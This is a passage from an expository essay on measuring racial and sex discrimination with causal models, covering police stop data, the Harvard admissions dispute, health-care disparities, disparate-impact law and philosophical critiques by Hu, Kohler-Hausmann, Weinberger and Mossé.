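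Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020), in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, avoid the need for *ρ* by asking how many times greater the risk of force is for a Black person whom the police see:

risk ratio = ratio among people stopped × (odds that a person stopped is Black ÷ odds that a person seen is Black)

In the example, the ratio among people stopped is 23.3/50 = 0.47. The odds that a person is Black are three to one among people stopped and even among people seen. Multiplying 0.47 by 3 gives 1.4, which matches the ratio of 7% to 5% in the table.

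For New York, the ratio among people stopped was 1.29. After the correction it was between 13.6 and 32.3, depending on which survey was used to approximate the people officers see. Nobody counts those people, so the surveys measured who lived in the area or had dealings with the police, which is a serious weakness. The Central Park precinct, for example, had 25 residents in the census data, and most of the people police meet there must live elsewhere. Knox and colleagues are sceptical of using population figures this way. The correction probably goes in the right direction, but its size deserves little weight.

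### A narrower question about prosecutors

Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, reply that records of people who have already been selected can still answer the question about what happened afterwards. Their main example has two decision-makers. An officer arrests someone and writes a report, and then a prosecutor reads the file and decides whether to bring charges:

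officer's perception of race → arrest

officer's perception of race → report → charge

prosecutor's perception of race → charge

criminal record → charge

Gaebler and colleagues want to estimate how the charging decision would change if the race stated in the file were changed after the arrest but before the prosecutor read it. They think this effect corresponds closely to disparate treatment by the prosecutor. The arrest has already happened by then, so it is background for this question, even if the officer discriminated. This is Greiner's approach, in which the analysis starts when the decision-maker first perceives race.

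The estimate requires two conditions. First, among arrested people with the same recorded characteristics, the race the prosecutor perceives must be unrelated to how the prosecutor would decide the case, both if they perceived the person as Black and if they perceived the person as white. Gaebler and colleagues call this "subset ignorability". In practice, the researcher needs data on nearly everything that influenced the prosecutor's decision. Second, the data must include both Black and white people with each combination of characteristics, or there would be nobody to compare.

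They tried this on simulated data in which officers discriminated in both arrests and reports. The analysis recovered the prosecutor's true bias when it included the reports, however biased the arrests were. Without the reports, it underestimated that bias, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value at most 30% of the time.

They then analysed 25,918 felony arrests of Black and white people in a large American county. Prosecutors charged 51% of the Black people and 50% of the white people. After they adjusted for criminal history, the alleged offence and other details, Black people were 0.8 percentage points less likely to be charged, but the margin of error included zero. Men were 2.5 points more likely to be charged than similar women.

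These results don't show whether the arrests were fair. Suppose a prosecutor charges everyone whose report describes a drug sale, and officers invent drug sales only when the suspect is Black. The prosecutor treats identical files identically, so the narrower effect is zero. Zero is the right answer if the complaint is about the prosecutor, but it poorly describes how the county treats Black people.

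Gaebler and colleagues note that every starting point leaves something out. An analysis that starts when an officer first sees somebody ignores whether the neighbourhood's racial make-up influenced the decision to patrol there. Knox and colleagues accept this limit on their own method, which holds the location of the encounter fixed.

### When the same officer makes both decisions

The two sides disagree most sharply about police use of force, where the same officer decides whether to stop somebody and what to do next. In *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* (2020), Knox and colleagues argue that if officers discriminate in their stops, and unrecorded suspicion affects both stops and force, subset ignorability can hold only by an extraordinary coincidence in which different biases cancel out exactly. In the jaywalking example, officers would have to be as violent towards people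 who jaywalk as towards people who commit assault.

Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that police use of force is a difficult case, because it is hard to imagine changing how an officer perceives someone's race halfway through an encounter. Their condition is plausible for a prosecutor whose decisions rest on a file that researchers can also read, but much less so for an officer who acts within seconds and writes the only account afterwards.

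Knox and colleagues also say that comparing stops always understates discrimination. *Bias both ways*, a note on the dispute, shows that this depends on one of their assumptions. It imagines two types of officer who each see the same number of people from a minority and from the rest of the population. One type is diligent and rarely violent. The other makes few stops but is often violent towards minorities:

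| Officers | Minority stops | Other stops | Force per minority stop | Force per other stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diligent | 600 | 500 | 20% | 10% |
| Lazy and violent | 200 | 100 | 90% | 10% |

The records would show force in 300 of 800 minority stops (37.5%) and 60 of 600 others (10%), a gap of 27.5 percentage points. To find the effect of race once a stop has happened, we average its effect over all 1,400 stops. Race adds 10 points to the chance of force in the 1,100 stops made by diligent officers and 80 points in the 300 made by violent ones, which averages 25 points. The gap in the records is larger than this effect because violent officers made a quarter of the minority stops but only a sixth of the others.

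Knox and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming that force is at least as likely in stops that anyone would have faced as in discriminatory ones. This is reasonable if discriminatory stops are mostly for trivial offences. It could be wrong if the officers who discriminate most in choosing whom to stop are also the most violent. Researchers can't tell which is true from the stop records, which don't identify the discriminatory stops.

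Data on people who weren't stopped would help more than further adjustments. Knox and colleagues suggested using highway cameras to record every passing driver. Aggarwal and colleagues later used similar data in *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025), which tracked the locations of 222,838 Lyft drivers in Florida. Drivers from racial and ethnic minorities were 24 to 33% more likely to receive a speeding citation than white drivers travelling at the same speed. Speed is a natural control here because speeding is the offence, and the researchers could measure it without relying on police officers.

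### Harvard's personal rating

In the Harvard admissions case, the disputed variable was a personal rating that Harvard's own admissions officers assigned. Students for Fair Admissions, a group opposed to racial preferences, sued Harvard in 2014, alleging that it discriminated against Asian American applicants. For the personal rating, officers judged qualities such as kindness and courage from essays, references and interviews. They also gave applicants separate academic, extracurricular and athletic ratings. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2019), Asian American applicants did well on the academic and extracurricular ratings but were weaker on the personal and athletic ones.

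Peter Arcidiacono, an economist who testified for the plaintiffs, left the personal rating out of his preferred model. He regarded it as one of the ways in which Harvard discriminated:

race → personal rating → admission

race → admission

David Card, the economist who testified for Harvard, included it. He concluded that the rating didn't reflect race, and that in any case it contained information that mattered to admissions. On his account, Asian American and white applicants differed in ways that admissions officers could read in the files but that the other variables in the data didn't capture:

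race ↔ qualities shown in the file → personal rating → admission

The double-headed arrow again means an association whose source lies outside the diagram. If Card was right, leaving out the rating would cause a difference between applicants to look like discrimination by Harvard. If Arcidiacono was right, including it would be like adjusting for a supervisor's evaluation in a pay case when the worker's sex affects that evaluation.

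The rating could also reflect both prejudice and real differences. Suppose that 20% of one group and 30% of another get a high personal rating, and that the groups are otherwise alike. A college admits 20% of people with a high rating and 4% of everyone else, so it admits 7.2% of the first group and 8.8% of the second. The gap is 1.6 percentage points in a model that leaves out the rating and zero in a model that includes it. If half of the difference in ratings comes from prejudice, then prejudice lowers the first group's admission rate by 0.8 points. The first model overstates that effect and the second misses it.

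The real models produced very different estimates. In an analysis published later, Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom estimated that Harvard would have admitted Asian Americans at a 19% higher rate without the penalty against them. That would raise a 5% admission rate to about 6%. Card's estimate was slightly negative but not statistically significant.

The personal rating can't account for all of that difference. When Arcidiacono and colleagues controlled for it, the penalty shrank by less than half. Card also included other variables that Arcidiacono omitted, fitted a separate model for each year's applicants, and didn't use interactions, which let the effect of one variable depend on another. Phenomenal World's *Direct Effects* (2020) observes that opposing experts in discrimination cases mostly agree on how to do the calculation but disagree about what to include in it.

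One way to test the personal rating for bias is to treat it as an outcome. Students for Fair Admissions' *Post Trial Brief* (2018) argues that Harvard penalised Asian Americans in the personal rating itself, as well as in the overall rating and the final decision. The trial judge, Allison Burroughs, accepted that Asian American applicants got lower personal ratings than white applicants with similar recorded characteristics. But this comparison has the same weakness as the one it is meant to check, because if the essays and references differed in ways the data didn't record, the ratings could differ without any bias at Harvard. Arcidiacono and colleagues think missing variables are unlikely to overturn their result about admissions, because Asian Americans were considerably stronger on the measured qualities and the model predicted decisions extremely well. These findings make a large unmeasured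 difference in the other direction less likely, but don't rule it out.

Burroughs ruled for Harvard in 2019. She gave weight to evidence outside the regressions, noting that the plaintiffs hadn't produced "a single admissions file that reflected any discriminatory animus", according to Harvard Magazine's *Full Report*. An appeals court upheld the decision in 2020. It distinguished between race being correlated with the personal rating and race influencing it, and agreed with Card that unquantifiable parts of an essay might explain the correlation, according to The College Fix's *Harvard admissions is not biased against Asian Americans, appeals court rules*.

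That is the difference between the two diagrams, and the courts chose between them partly by deciding which side had to prove what. Finding no openly hostile file is weak evidence against a small bias spread over thousands of ratings, since no single rating would look wrong. But the plaintiffs alleged intentional discrimination, and a gap with two plausible explanations didn't prove it. The Supreme Court ruled against Harvard in 2023 because of its open use of race in admissions, so the Court didn't need to decide which expert had the better model.

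### Which gaps in health care count as disparities?

Health researchers have tried to decide what to control for before anyone sees the data. In its 2003 report *Unequal Treatment*, the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, defined a disparity as a difference in care between racial groups that doesn't come from clinical need or patients' preferences. The definition also excludes differences due to "access-related factors", but researchers who apply it generally count differences due to income and insurance as part of the disparity.

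Suppose that a hospital performs a heart procedure on 60% of its white patients with chest pain and 40% of its Black patients. Of the 20-point gap, 4 points come from clinical need, 1 from preferences, 9 from income and insurance, and 6 from everything else, including how doctors treat similar patients. If these parts simply add up, the size of the disparity depends on which reasons we accept:

| Reasons accepted as legitimate | Disparity |
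|---|---|
| None | 20 points |
| Need and preferences | 15 points |
| Need, preferences, income and insurance | 6 points |

The second row follows the Institute of Medicine's definition as researchers usually apply it. The last row is the coefficient on race that a standard regression including every variable would give. It is the relevant figure for someone who wants to know whether doctors treat otherwise similar patients differently. A health minister who could extend insurance to everyone has little reason to leave out the part of the gap that comes from differences in insurance.

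To calculate the 15 points, an analyst fits a model with all the variables, gives the Black patients the same distribution of clinical need as the white patients, and leaves their incomes and insurance as they are. The model then predicts how many of them would get the procedure. Leaving income out of the regression wouldn't work, because need and income are related and the estimated effect of need would include some of the effect of income.

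Cook, McGuire and colleagues compared several of these methods in 2010, using the same American survey data on mental health care spending. Methods that followed the Institute of Medicine's definition gave similar results. Their estimates of the disparity were all larger than the coefficient on race, because the coefficient excluded the part that came through income and insurance.

Even an accepted reason for treating groups differently can have an unfair history. If poverty causes more diabetes among Black patients, they need more insulin, and a hospital that prescribes it is treating them properly. We should therefore control for clinical need when we judge the hospital's prescribing. But a study of why Black people are in worse health shouldn't control for diabetes, because that would remove part of the difference being studied. Patients' preferences raise a similar problem when, for example,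 a patient refuses surgery because the hospital treated her mother badly.

### What a race coefficient can mean

VanderWeele and Robinson interpret the adjusted gap as the inequality that would remain if socioeconomic status were distributed equally. This interpretation doesn't depend on calling any variable legitimate. In the hospital example, adjusting only for income and insurance would leave 11 of the 20 points. Equalising income and insurance would therefore close 9 points of the gap, and the hospital or the government would have to close the other 11 by other means.

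This reading requires that income and insurance share no hidden common causes with treatment. If people with good insurance also tend to live near better hospitals, some of the 9 points may come from distance, and giving everyone insurance would achieve less than calculated. VanderWeele and Robinson make their causal claim about socioeconomic status instead of race. An intervention on socioeconomic status is easier to imagine, but the confounding may be worse.

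John Jackson, an epidemiologist, separates the moral choice from the causal one. He calls a variable "allowable" if we judge it a legitimate reason for a difference between groups. To measure a disparity, we compare the groups after giving them the same distribution of the allowable variables, leaving all other variables as they are. In a study of heart procedures, we might allow age but not insurance. We don't need to know whether age is a confounder or a mediator, because we adjust for it on moral grounds rather than to isolate an effect of race.

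Jackson's method then estimates how much of the disparity would disappear if we changed something specific. Suppose Black patients' blood pressure is under control less often than white patients', and doctors are slower to increase Black patients' medication. Because doctors should sometimes hold back, for instance when a patient has kidney disease, we might imagine them increasing medication equally often for Black and white patients with the same medical conditions, rather than for the two groups overall. This requires a second list of allowable variables for the treatment decision, which can differ from the list for the outcome. We still need a causal diagram at this stage, because we are predicting how a change in prescribing would affect blood pressure.

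Allowability makes it easy to see where two researchers disagree. One can put insurance on the list of allowable variables and the other can leave it off, even if both describe correctly how insurance works. It doesn't settle which researcher is right. Like Kilbertus and colleagues' resolving variables, it also runs into difficulty when someone accepts a variable as a reason for one decision but not for another.

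### How the law sorts acceptable reasons from unacceptable ones

Courts have to answer that question in order to decide a case. Suppose that a firm considers only full-time staff for promotion, and that 90% of its men but only 50% of its women work full time:

sex → full-time work → promotion

sex → promotion

**Disparate treatment.** A woman who alleges intentional discrimination has to show that the firm treated her worse because she is a woman. Binkyte and colleagues describe the usual test in discrimination law as a "but-for" question, which asks whether the outcome would have been different but for the protected characteristic. If the firm promotes full-time women as often as full-time men and turns down part-timers of both sexes, it has a good defense. This comparison holds full-time work fixed, and the firm doesn't have to prove that its rule against promoting part-timers is sensible.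 The firm would lose if it had adopted the rule to keep women out, but the figures for full-time staff wouldn't reveal that motive.

**Disparate impact.** Under American employment law, the same woman can instead challenge the rule. She has to identify the practice and show that it disproportionately excludes women, which the 50% and 90% figures would help her do. The firm must then show that the rule is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Even if it succeeds, she can still win by identifying an alternative that would serve the firm's purpose with less effect on women, if the firm refuses to adopt it. Full-time work can't simply be controlled for at the start, because the parties are disputing whether it is an acceptable reason.

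Under EU law, a neutral rule that puts one group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful indirect discrimination unless it is objectively justified, meaning that it has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way of achieving it. In *Bilka* (1986), a German department store restricted part-time workers' access to its occupational pension, and most of the workers affected were women. The store said it wanted to discourage part-time work because part-timers tended to refuse late afternoon and Saturday shifts. The European Court of Justice held that the store had to show that the restriction met a real business need and was suitable and necessary for meeting it. The court left the national court to decide whether the store had shown this.

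The American and European tests are similar, but they divide the burden of proof differently. In the United States, the worker has to produce the less harmful alternative. In the EU, the employer has to show that the rule is necessary, which is difficult if an obvious alternative exists. A firm could therefore lose in Germany and win in the United States with the same staff, rule and causal diagram. EU law generally doesn't let an employer justify direct discrimination by showing that it was necessary, apart from specific exceptions such as genuine occupational requirements.

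All three tests concern reasons, and courts often rule on a particular use of a variable. A court might accept that a shop manager has to work full time but not that a stock analyst does, so "full-time work" would be allowable only for the promotion to shop manager.

### Federal enforcement in the United States

The American government has largely stopped using the second test. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. In December 2025, the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal funds. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of June 2026 and the EEOC's proposal to withdraw its guidelines extended this change to employment.

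An executive order can't repeal a statute, and the Office of Legal Counsel's opinions don't bind the courts. In 1991, Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination. Workers can still sue on that basis, so the woman in the example could still make the firm justify its rule. But she would probably have to do it without the EEOC's help and pay for her own lawyer and statistician.

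## Is the line between race and its effects found or drawn?

In the disputes over police stops, Harvard's ratings and part-time work, both sides treated race or sex and the disputed factor as separate variables. Two American scholars, the philosopher Lily Hu and the legal scholar and sociologist Issa Kohler-Hausmann, question that assumption. One objection is that the size of a direct effect depends on how much detail the diagram includes. The other is that some of what researchers call the effects of race or sex is part of what race or sex is. A person can accept the first objection and reject the second.

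### Two diagrams of the same wages

Hu set out the first objection in a 2020 essay for Phenomenal World, using the example of race and wages. Black and white Americans tend to work in different parts of the labour market, which pay differently. One diagram has a node for this:

race → position in the labour market → wages

race → wages

A simpler diagram has only the second arrow.

Suppose race lowers Black workers' pay by $500 a month, and $350 of this comes from the kinds of job they get. The direct effect of race is $150 in the first diagram and $500 in the second. Yet the two people who drew them may agree about everything that happens in the labour market. The second person regards the divided labour market as part of how race affects wages, and doesn't give it a separate node. Hu compares this to drawing an arrow from striking a match to fire without adding a node for oxygen.

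Here both diagrams are correct, because a DAG can leave out a mediator without error, although it can't leave out a common cause. Learning more about the labour market therefore won't help us choose between them. The earlier disagreements about arrows were different, because if one person thinks management is a mediator and another thinks it is a confounder, at least one of them is wrong.

A statistician might answer that this is familiar, since leaving rank out of the pay diagram, for example, raised the direct effect of sex from €50 to €170. Hu accepts the statistical point. The problem arises when someone calls one of the two figures the amount of discrimination. An analyst could keep adding mediators, such as neighbourhood poverty and relatives' criminal records, until almost nothing remained of the $500, without discovering anything that someone using the simple diagram would deny.

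To justify stopping at a particular diagram, we would have to explain what the direct effect is supposed to be. Hu distinguishes two accounts. On the negative account, discrimination is whatever remains after we take out all the indirect effects, so its size depends on which mediators we drew. On the positive account, discrimination is a particular mechanism, usually racial animus (dislike of people of some race). Animus doesn't depend on the diagram, but a regression measures only the remainder, so the analyst has to assume that animus produced it. The $150 might instead come from employers' guesses about productivity, or from an unmeasured mediator such as who hears about vacancies.

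Hu's objection doesn't affect the total effect, which is $500 in both diagrams. It is also less of a problem for methods such as Nabi and Shpitser's, which require somebody to say openly which paths are unfair. But it still applies to them, because a single path can mix fair and unfair causes, as the path through "relationship" did in the Adult data. We can stop adding detail once we would call each path fair or unfair as a whole, and people with different moral views will stop at different diagrams.

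### What an audit study compares

Hu argues that an audit study alone doesn't reveal what a gap in callbacks means, even when employers receive the same CV from Greg and from Jamal and there seems to be no mediator left to argue about. Suppose that another experiment with the same design compared Katies with Claires, and the Katies got more callbacks. Nobody would conclude that employers were prejudiced against Claires, because people called Claire aren't a social group that anyone singles out. We read the Greg and Jamal experiment as evidence of racial discrimination because we already know that the names indicate race, and we know something about how employers have treated Black Americans.

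The applicants are also identical only in some respects. Experimenters give Greg and Jamal the same schooling and experience, but they don't specify the men's favourite colours. If Greg and Jamal liked different colours, we would still object to an employer who called back only Greg. The experimenters have therefore judged which similarities entitle two applicants to equal treatment.

Hu agrees that these studies provide evidence of discrimination but objects to using them to define it, because equal callbacks for equal CVs are a low standard. An employer could meet it and still require experience in a trade that has rarely taken Black apprentices.

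### A concept that describes and condemns

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, explains why so much depends on background knowledge. The title refers to a 1984 comedy sketch in which Murphy, who is Black, wears white make-up and finds that a bank will lend him $50,000 without collateral. Kohler-Hausmann argues that discrimination is a "thick ethical concept", a term she takes from philosopher Bernard Williams. Calling an act cowardly, for example, condemns it and also describes it as giving way to fear, whereas calling it bad condemns it but says little about what happened. In the same way, calling a decision discriminatory describes it as drawing on what a social category means in a particular society, and condemns it for doing so.

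*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) describes an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. The causal diagram has an arrow from earlobes to admission, just as another might have one from sex to admission. The officer is being irrational and unkind, but earlobes make no difference to anything else in these applicants' lives. If schools also steered children with attached earlobes away from mathematics, the rejection would be part of a wider pattern, and we would have a reason to ban discrimination by earlobe.

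Kohler-Hausmann defines an act as discriminatory if it acts on or reproduces some aspect of a social category in a morally objectionable way. Applying this definition requires an account of what the category is and a theory of fair treatment. She deliberately supplies neither, because she aims to show that nobody can detect discrimination without them.

A thick concept can still have a causal part. "Murder", for example, both describes and condemns an act, and nobody can commit murder without causing a death. So we could accept the whole argument about thick concepts and still hold that a decision is discriminatory only if race made a difference to it. Kohler-Hausmann rejects this too, because she thinks it makes no sense to ask what race alone did, just as it makes no sense to ask what effect being Germany rather than Uruguay has on a country if its history, language and institutions are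 held equal. She needs the second objection to defend that claim.

### Effects that are part of the category

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann begin with religion. Attending Mass and accepting the authority of the Pope are part of what Catholicism is, and part of what makes a particular person a Catholic, so drawing arrows to them from being Catholic would mistake parts for effects. A cause comes before its effect, whereas a thing and its parts exist at the same time. Similarly, August doesn't cause summer in the northern hemisphere, because summer there includes August by definition.

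This matters because causal models require modularity. If the Catholic diagram were right, we could send every Catholic to a synagogue on Saturdays instead of to Mass on Sundays without changing what being Catholic means or any of its other effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think this is plainly false.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make the same argument about the Berkeley diagram, which has an arrow from sex to department. They argue that in our society, part of being a woman is that other people regard mathematics as a subject for men and steer you elsewhere. To find the direct effect of sex on admission, we imagine men and women applying to the mathematics department at the same rate, and assume that the committee would treat women as it does now. But if that many women applied, being a woman would no longer mean the same thing, and the committee might treat women differently. They compare this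 to taking a hydrogen from a water molecule, which leaves a hydroxide ion with its own chemical properties. They would like researchers to diagram what makes up a category as well as what it causes.

The argument is stronger for whole societies than for individuals. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann acknowledge that one Catholic can stop going to Mass without changing Catholicism. Likewise, a woman who applied to study mechanical engineering at Berkeley in 1973 didn't change what it meant to be a woman, and we can sensibly ask whether the department would have admitted her if she had been a man. They reply that researchers care about such cases only as evidence of general patterns, which may be true, but a court hearing her complaint would care about her individual case.

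The objection is serious for large changes. Kohler-Hausmann asks why we should expect race to affect health in the same way in the world that VanderWeele and Robinson imagine, where racial groups have the same distribution of socioeconomic status. If Black people were no longer poorer than white people, doctors might have different beliefs about their Black patients, and some of the remaining 11 points in the hospital example might also disappear. The calculation is more reliable for a scheme that insures a few thousand people than for one that changes the whole country.

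Hu and Kohler-Hausmann don't explain how to decide which features are part of a category. We need some limit, because if low pay were part of what being a woman is, we couldn't say that a woman's sex had lowered her pay.

### What does a prosecutor perceive?

Greiner and Rubin propose studying perceived race, which doesn't require anyone's own race to change and so might seem to avoid the second objection. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann answer this proposal in *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters* (2024).

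They imagine a society that believes in witches, where an anthropologist shows people a woman moving her lips and waving a stick. In one version she has warts and a pointed hat, and viewers see a witch casting a spell. In the other she has neither, and viewers see a woman talking to herself and waving a branch. The warts and hat change what action the viewers see.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think that perceiving race works in a similar way. They cite studies in which typically Black names led people to make assumptions about income and criminal records, and one in which people were more likely to see a push as violent if a Black man did it. A prosecutor may be surprised to read that a Black man has no previous arrests, but expect it of a white man. If both men were arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn, the prosecutor may be surprised only by the white man's presence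 there. Matching the two men on record and location therefore makes one of them more unusual than the other.

The same number of arrests can also suggest different numbers of offences, depending on a person's race. Suppose that police make an arrest for one in ten offences by white people and one in five by Black people. Two arrests would then suggest about 20 offences by a white man and 10 by a Black man. A prosecutor could treat the two men alike because they have the same number of arrests, or be more lenient with the one who has probably committed fewer offences. If leniency is right, a study that finds higher charging rates for white people than for Black people with the same number of arrests hasn't found discrimination against white people. The 2024 paper makes this point about prosecutors who take account of discriminatory policing.

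Many researchers say they are measuring both the effect of perceived race and disparate treatment. These aims conflict if perceiving someone as Black includes assuming he has a criminal record. To measure the whole effect of the perception, researchers would have to let that assumption vary with race. Most studies instead hold the criminal record fixed, because the researchers think people with equal records deserve equal treatment. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann don't object to such moral choices, but they want researchers to state and defend them.

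They apply this to the study by Gaebler and colleagues, which found almost no racial gap in charging but left aside any discrimination in the arrests. Earlier discrimination has also shaped what prosecutors believe about Black people, so starting the analysis at the charging decision doesn't remove its effects.

None of this changes the figure that Gaebler and colleagues calculated. A structural equation can let the effect of a criminal record depend on the person's race, and an experimenter can still send prosecutors two files that differ only in the name. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann themselves say that empirical tests of discrimination are possible. Their argument shows that inferring no discrimination from a gap of nearly zero requires a further, non-statistical premise that prosecutors ought to treat equal records equally. Many people would accept that premise.

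### A degree from Barnard

A CV with a women's college on it raises both objections. Barnard is a women's college in New York, affiliated with Columbia University, which admits men and women. Suppose that an audit study sends out otherwise identical CVs and gets these callback rates:

| College | Andrew | Anne |
|---|---|---|
| Columbia | 12% | 10% |
| A mixed college as selective as Barnard | 11% | 9% |
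| Barnard | | 7% |

Suppose also that all the firm's real male applicants went to Columbia, while half the women went to Columbia and half to Barnard. The women's callback rate is then 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 7 = 8.5%, which is 3.5 points below the men's.

The objection from detail applies here. In a diagram with only sex and callbacks, the direct effect is the whole 3.5 points. If we add college as a mediator and compare men and women who all went to Columbia, the direct effect is 2 points and the other 1.5 run through college, even though the firm behaves the same way in both cases.

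The natural indirect effect keeps the firm's treatment of men and gives them the women's colleges. To calculate it, we would need the callback rate for men who went to Barnard, which is the blank cell in the table. An employer who received a man's CV listing Barnard would probably think it was a mistake. We can't change only the applicant's sex, because Barnard is partly defined by the sex of its students. We got the 2 and the 1.5 by changing the treatment first and the college second, which avoids the blank cell.

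Even the comparison at Columbia may not hold everything fixed. Kohler-Hausmann points out that an employer may read the same high-school diploma differently for a Black and a white applicant, because American schools are so unequal. An employer might also assume that Anne studied literature at Columbia and Andrew studied physics. We could state their subjects on the CVs, but then a woman with a physics degree might seem exceptional. On her view, we have to decide what the firm owes to women with these degrees before we can treat the 2 points as a measure of discrimination. We would also have to decide whether it is wrong to value a degree less because it comes from a women's college.

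### Changing the signal

Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, defends causal tests without claiming that anyone can change a person's race. An audit study changes a signal of race, such as a name. We give the signal the value it would normally have if the person belonged to the other group, and see whether the decision changes:

race → signal → decision

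The name matters only because of what it indicates. In a 2004 American audit study, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan chose names using birth certificates and a survey. They rejected Maurice and Jerome, which were disproportionately Black names on the certificates, because survey respondents didn't perceive them that way.

Weinberger denies that a socially constructed category must be made up of its signals. For example, society has decided to value an original painting far above a near-perfect copy. We can't turn a copy into an original to test whether authenticity affects the price, but we can list an original as a copy and see what people offer. The label is a signal of authenticity, and changing it doesn't change whether the painting is an original.

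Weinberger answers an example of Kohler-Hausmann's in the same way. On an imaginary island, a privileged class called Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the pavement to let them pass. She argues that we can't understand this by asking what a cape does, because the cape matters only as a sign of a social order. Weinberger agrees that lending someone a cape wouldn't explain why Royals are privileged, but says it would be a good way to find out whether people treat Royals differently, if we weren't sure.

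The method also covers some studies in which nobody changes a name. Darkness, for example, makes it hard for police to see a driver's race. If Black drivers make up a larger share of those stopped in daylight than at night, this suggests that police use race when they can see it. The comparison works only if night-time stops are a fair guide to what would happen by day without discrimination.

We apply the method to a Barnard graduate called Anne by asking what her CV would have looked like if she were a man. The name would be Andrew, and the college couldn't be Barnard. If we replace Barnard with Columbia, the callback rate rises from 7% to 12%, but one point of that comes from Columbia's higher standing. If we use a mixed college as selective as Barnard, the rate is 11%, a gap of 4 points. This seems the better comparison, since it changes what the degree indicates about sex but not about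 ability.

Somebody else may regard the college as a qualification that a firm can judge as it likes. That person would change only the name, find a 2-point gap at Columbia and have no test for Barnard graduates. Weinberger accepts that the choice is partly moral. He notes that qualifications also carry information about race and sex, and that we leave them unchanged when we think an employer who considers them isn't discriminating. So somebody has to draw the line by deciding what to change on the CV before the experiment can find out how employers respond.

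This answers the second objection for a short written application, but only partly answers the first. The 4 points result from a specific change to a CV, so they are more than an unexplained remainder, but we still needed a moral judgement to choose that change. The method is also less help with the wage diagrams, because changing a CV does not change the labour market.

Weinberger thinks the method fails when the list of signals has no clear end. After the first presidential debate of 2016, academics staged a play in which a man repeated Hillary Clinton's words and gestures and a woman repeated Donald Trump's. Many in the audience disliked the male Clinton more than they had disliked the real one, and some wondered why he smiled so much. Their reaction doesn't settle whether Clinton's sex counted against her, because people react differently to a smiling man and a smiling woman. Perhaps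 the actor should have smiled less, and he might also have needed different clothes, jokes and tone of voice. With enough of these changes, we would be comparing two different people and could no longer tell whether sex had made the difference.

Kohler-Hausmann gives a similar example, in which a man and a woman wear the same dress to a job interview. The employer would be reacting to a man in a dress as well as to his sex. Weinberger concludes that causal questions about race and sex make sense only in some settings. He doesn't think we can give them up, because the law has to distinguish an employer who rejects someone because of race from one who simply dislikes the applicant.

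### Putting the category on another level

In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues think that Weinberger concedes too much. They ask what is left for gender to consist of if names, clothes, education and work are all signals of it. They accept, for the sake of argument, that such features are part of gender, and reply that gender belongs in one model and its parts in another. They develop this approach for gender but say it applies equally to race.

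The paper explains the idea with a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. A detailed model has shades, such as crimson, scarlet, cyan and turquoise, while a simpler model has only red and blue. Crimson and scarlet map to red, and cyan and turquoise map to blue. We can't put "red" and "crimson" in the same causal model, because changing a crimson object to blue also changes its shade, which violates modularity. They can appear in separate models, since modularity has to hold only within each one.

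The map has to pass a test called causal consistency. Write τ for the map, *I* for a change in the detailed model and P for the probabilities of the outcomes after a change:

τ(P_detailed after *I*) = P_simple after τ(*I*)

The left side changes the details and then translates the result into the simple model. The right side translates the change first and then makes it in the simple model. We can repaint a crimson object cyan and see whether the bird pecks, or we can work out what changing red to blue would do. Both give the same answer because the bird pecks at every shade of red and no shade of blue. If it pecked at crimson but not at scarlet, red would have no single effect on pecking.

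In the hiring example, the detailed model contains names, colleges and everything else on the CV, and the simple model contains only gender and callbacks. The map assigns Anne's CVs from Columbia and Barnard to "woman", and Andrew's CVs to "man". Replacing Anne's Columbia CV with Andrew's Columbia CV raises the callback rate by 2 points, and replacing her Barnard CV with his from an equally selective mixed college raises it by 4. Both replacements change "woman" to "man" in the simple model, but their effects differ, so the test fails and gender has no single effect on callbacks in this example.

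Mossé and colleagues allow for approximate consistency, in which the two sides of the equation may differ by a small amount. They also discuss ways of combining unequal effects, such as taking the average, which is 3 points here if half the women went to each college, or the largest, which is 4. They regard the choice as partly moral. An average describes the typical woman's experience, but the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw argued that we should look to the women whom discrimination affects most, particularly Black women. Another option is a simple model with more categories, so that graduates of women's colleges count separately.

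Using two levels also makes experiments like the one with the dress easier to interpret. In a single model, keeping the applicants' clothes the same implies that clothes aren't part of gender. With two levels, we can accept that clothes are part of gender and still compare men in skirts with women in skirts, because we think employers ought to treat them alike. Mossé and colleagues call this the question of normative relevance, and they don't claim to remove it. Hu found the same choice in the CVs of Greg and Jamal.

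Sometimes people disagree about the category itself. In *Bostock* (2020), the US Supreme Court considered the case of a man whose employer had fired him for being gay. The majority reasoned that the employer wouldn't have fired a woman for being attracted to men, so firing him was sex discrimination. The dissenting judges compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. Mossé and colleagues suggest that a map could treat "gender-nonconforming man" as a separate gender category. Changing a man's sexual orientation would then change his gender in the model, and firing him for his orientation would be gender discrimination. Someone who shares the dissenting judges' view would draw a different map.

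This answers the argument that causal models can't represent a category and its parts, but it leaves open whether any plausible map of gender or race is consistent enough to be useful. Mossé and colleagues say that evidence has to settle this partly, and that a map might work in one setting and fail in another. An employer who marks down women's names and women's colleges by the same amount would be easier to model than the one in the example.

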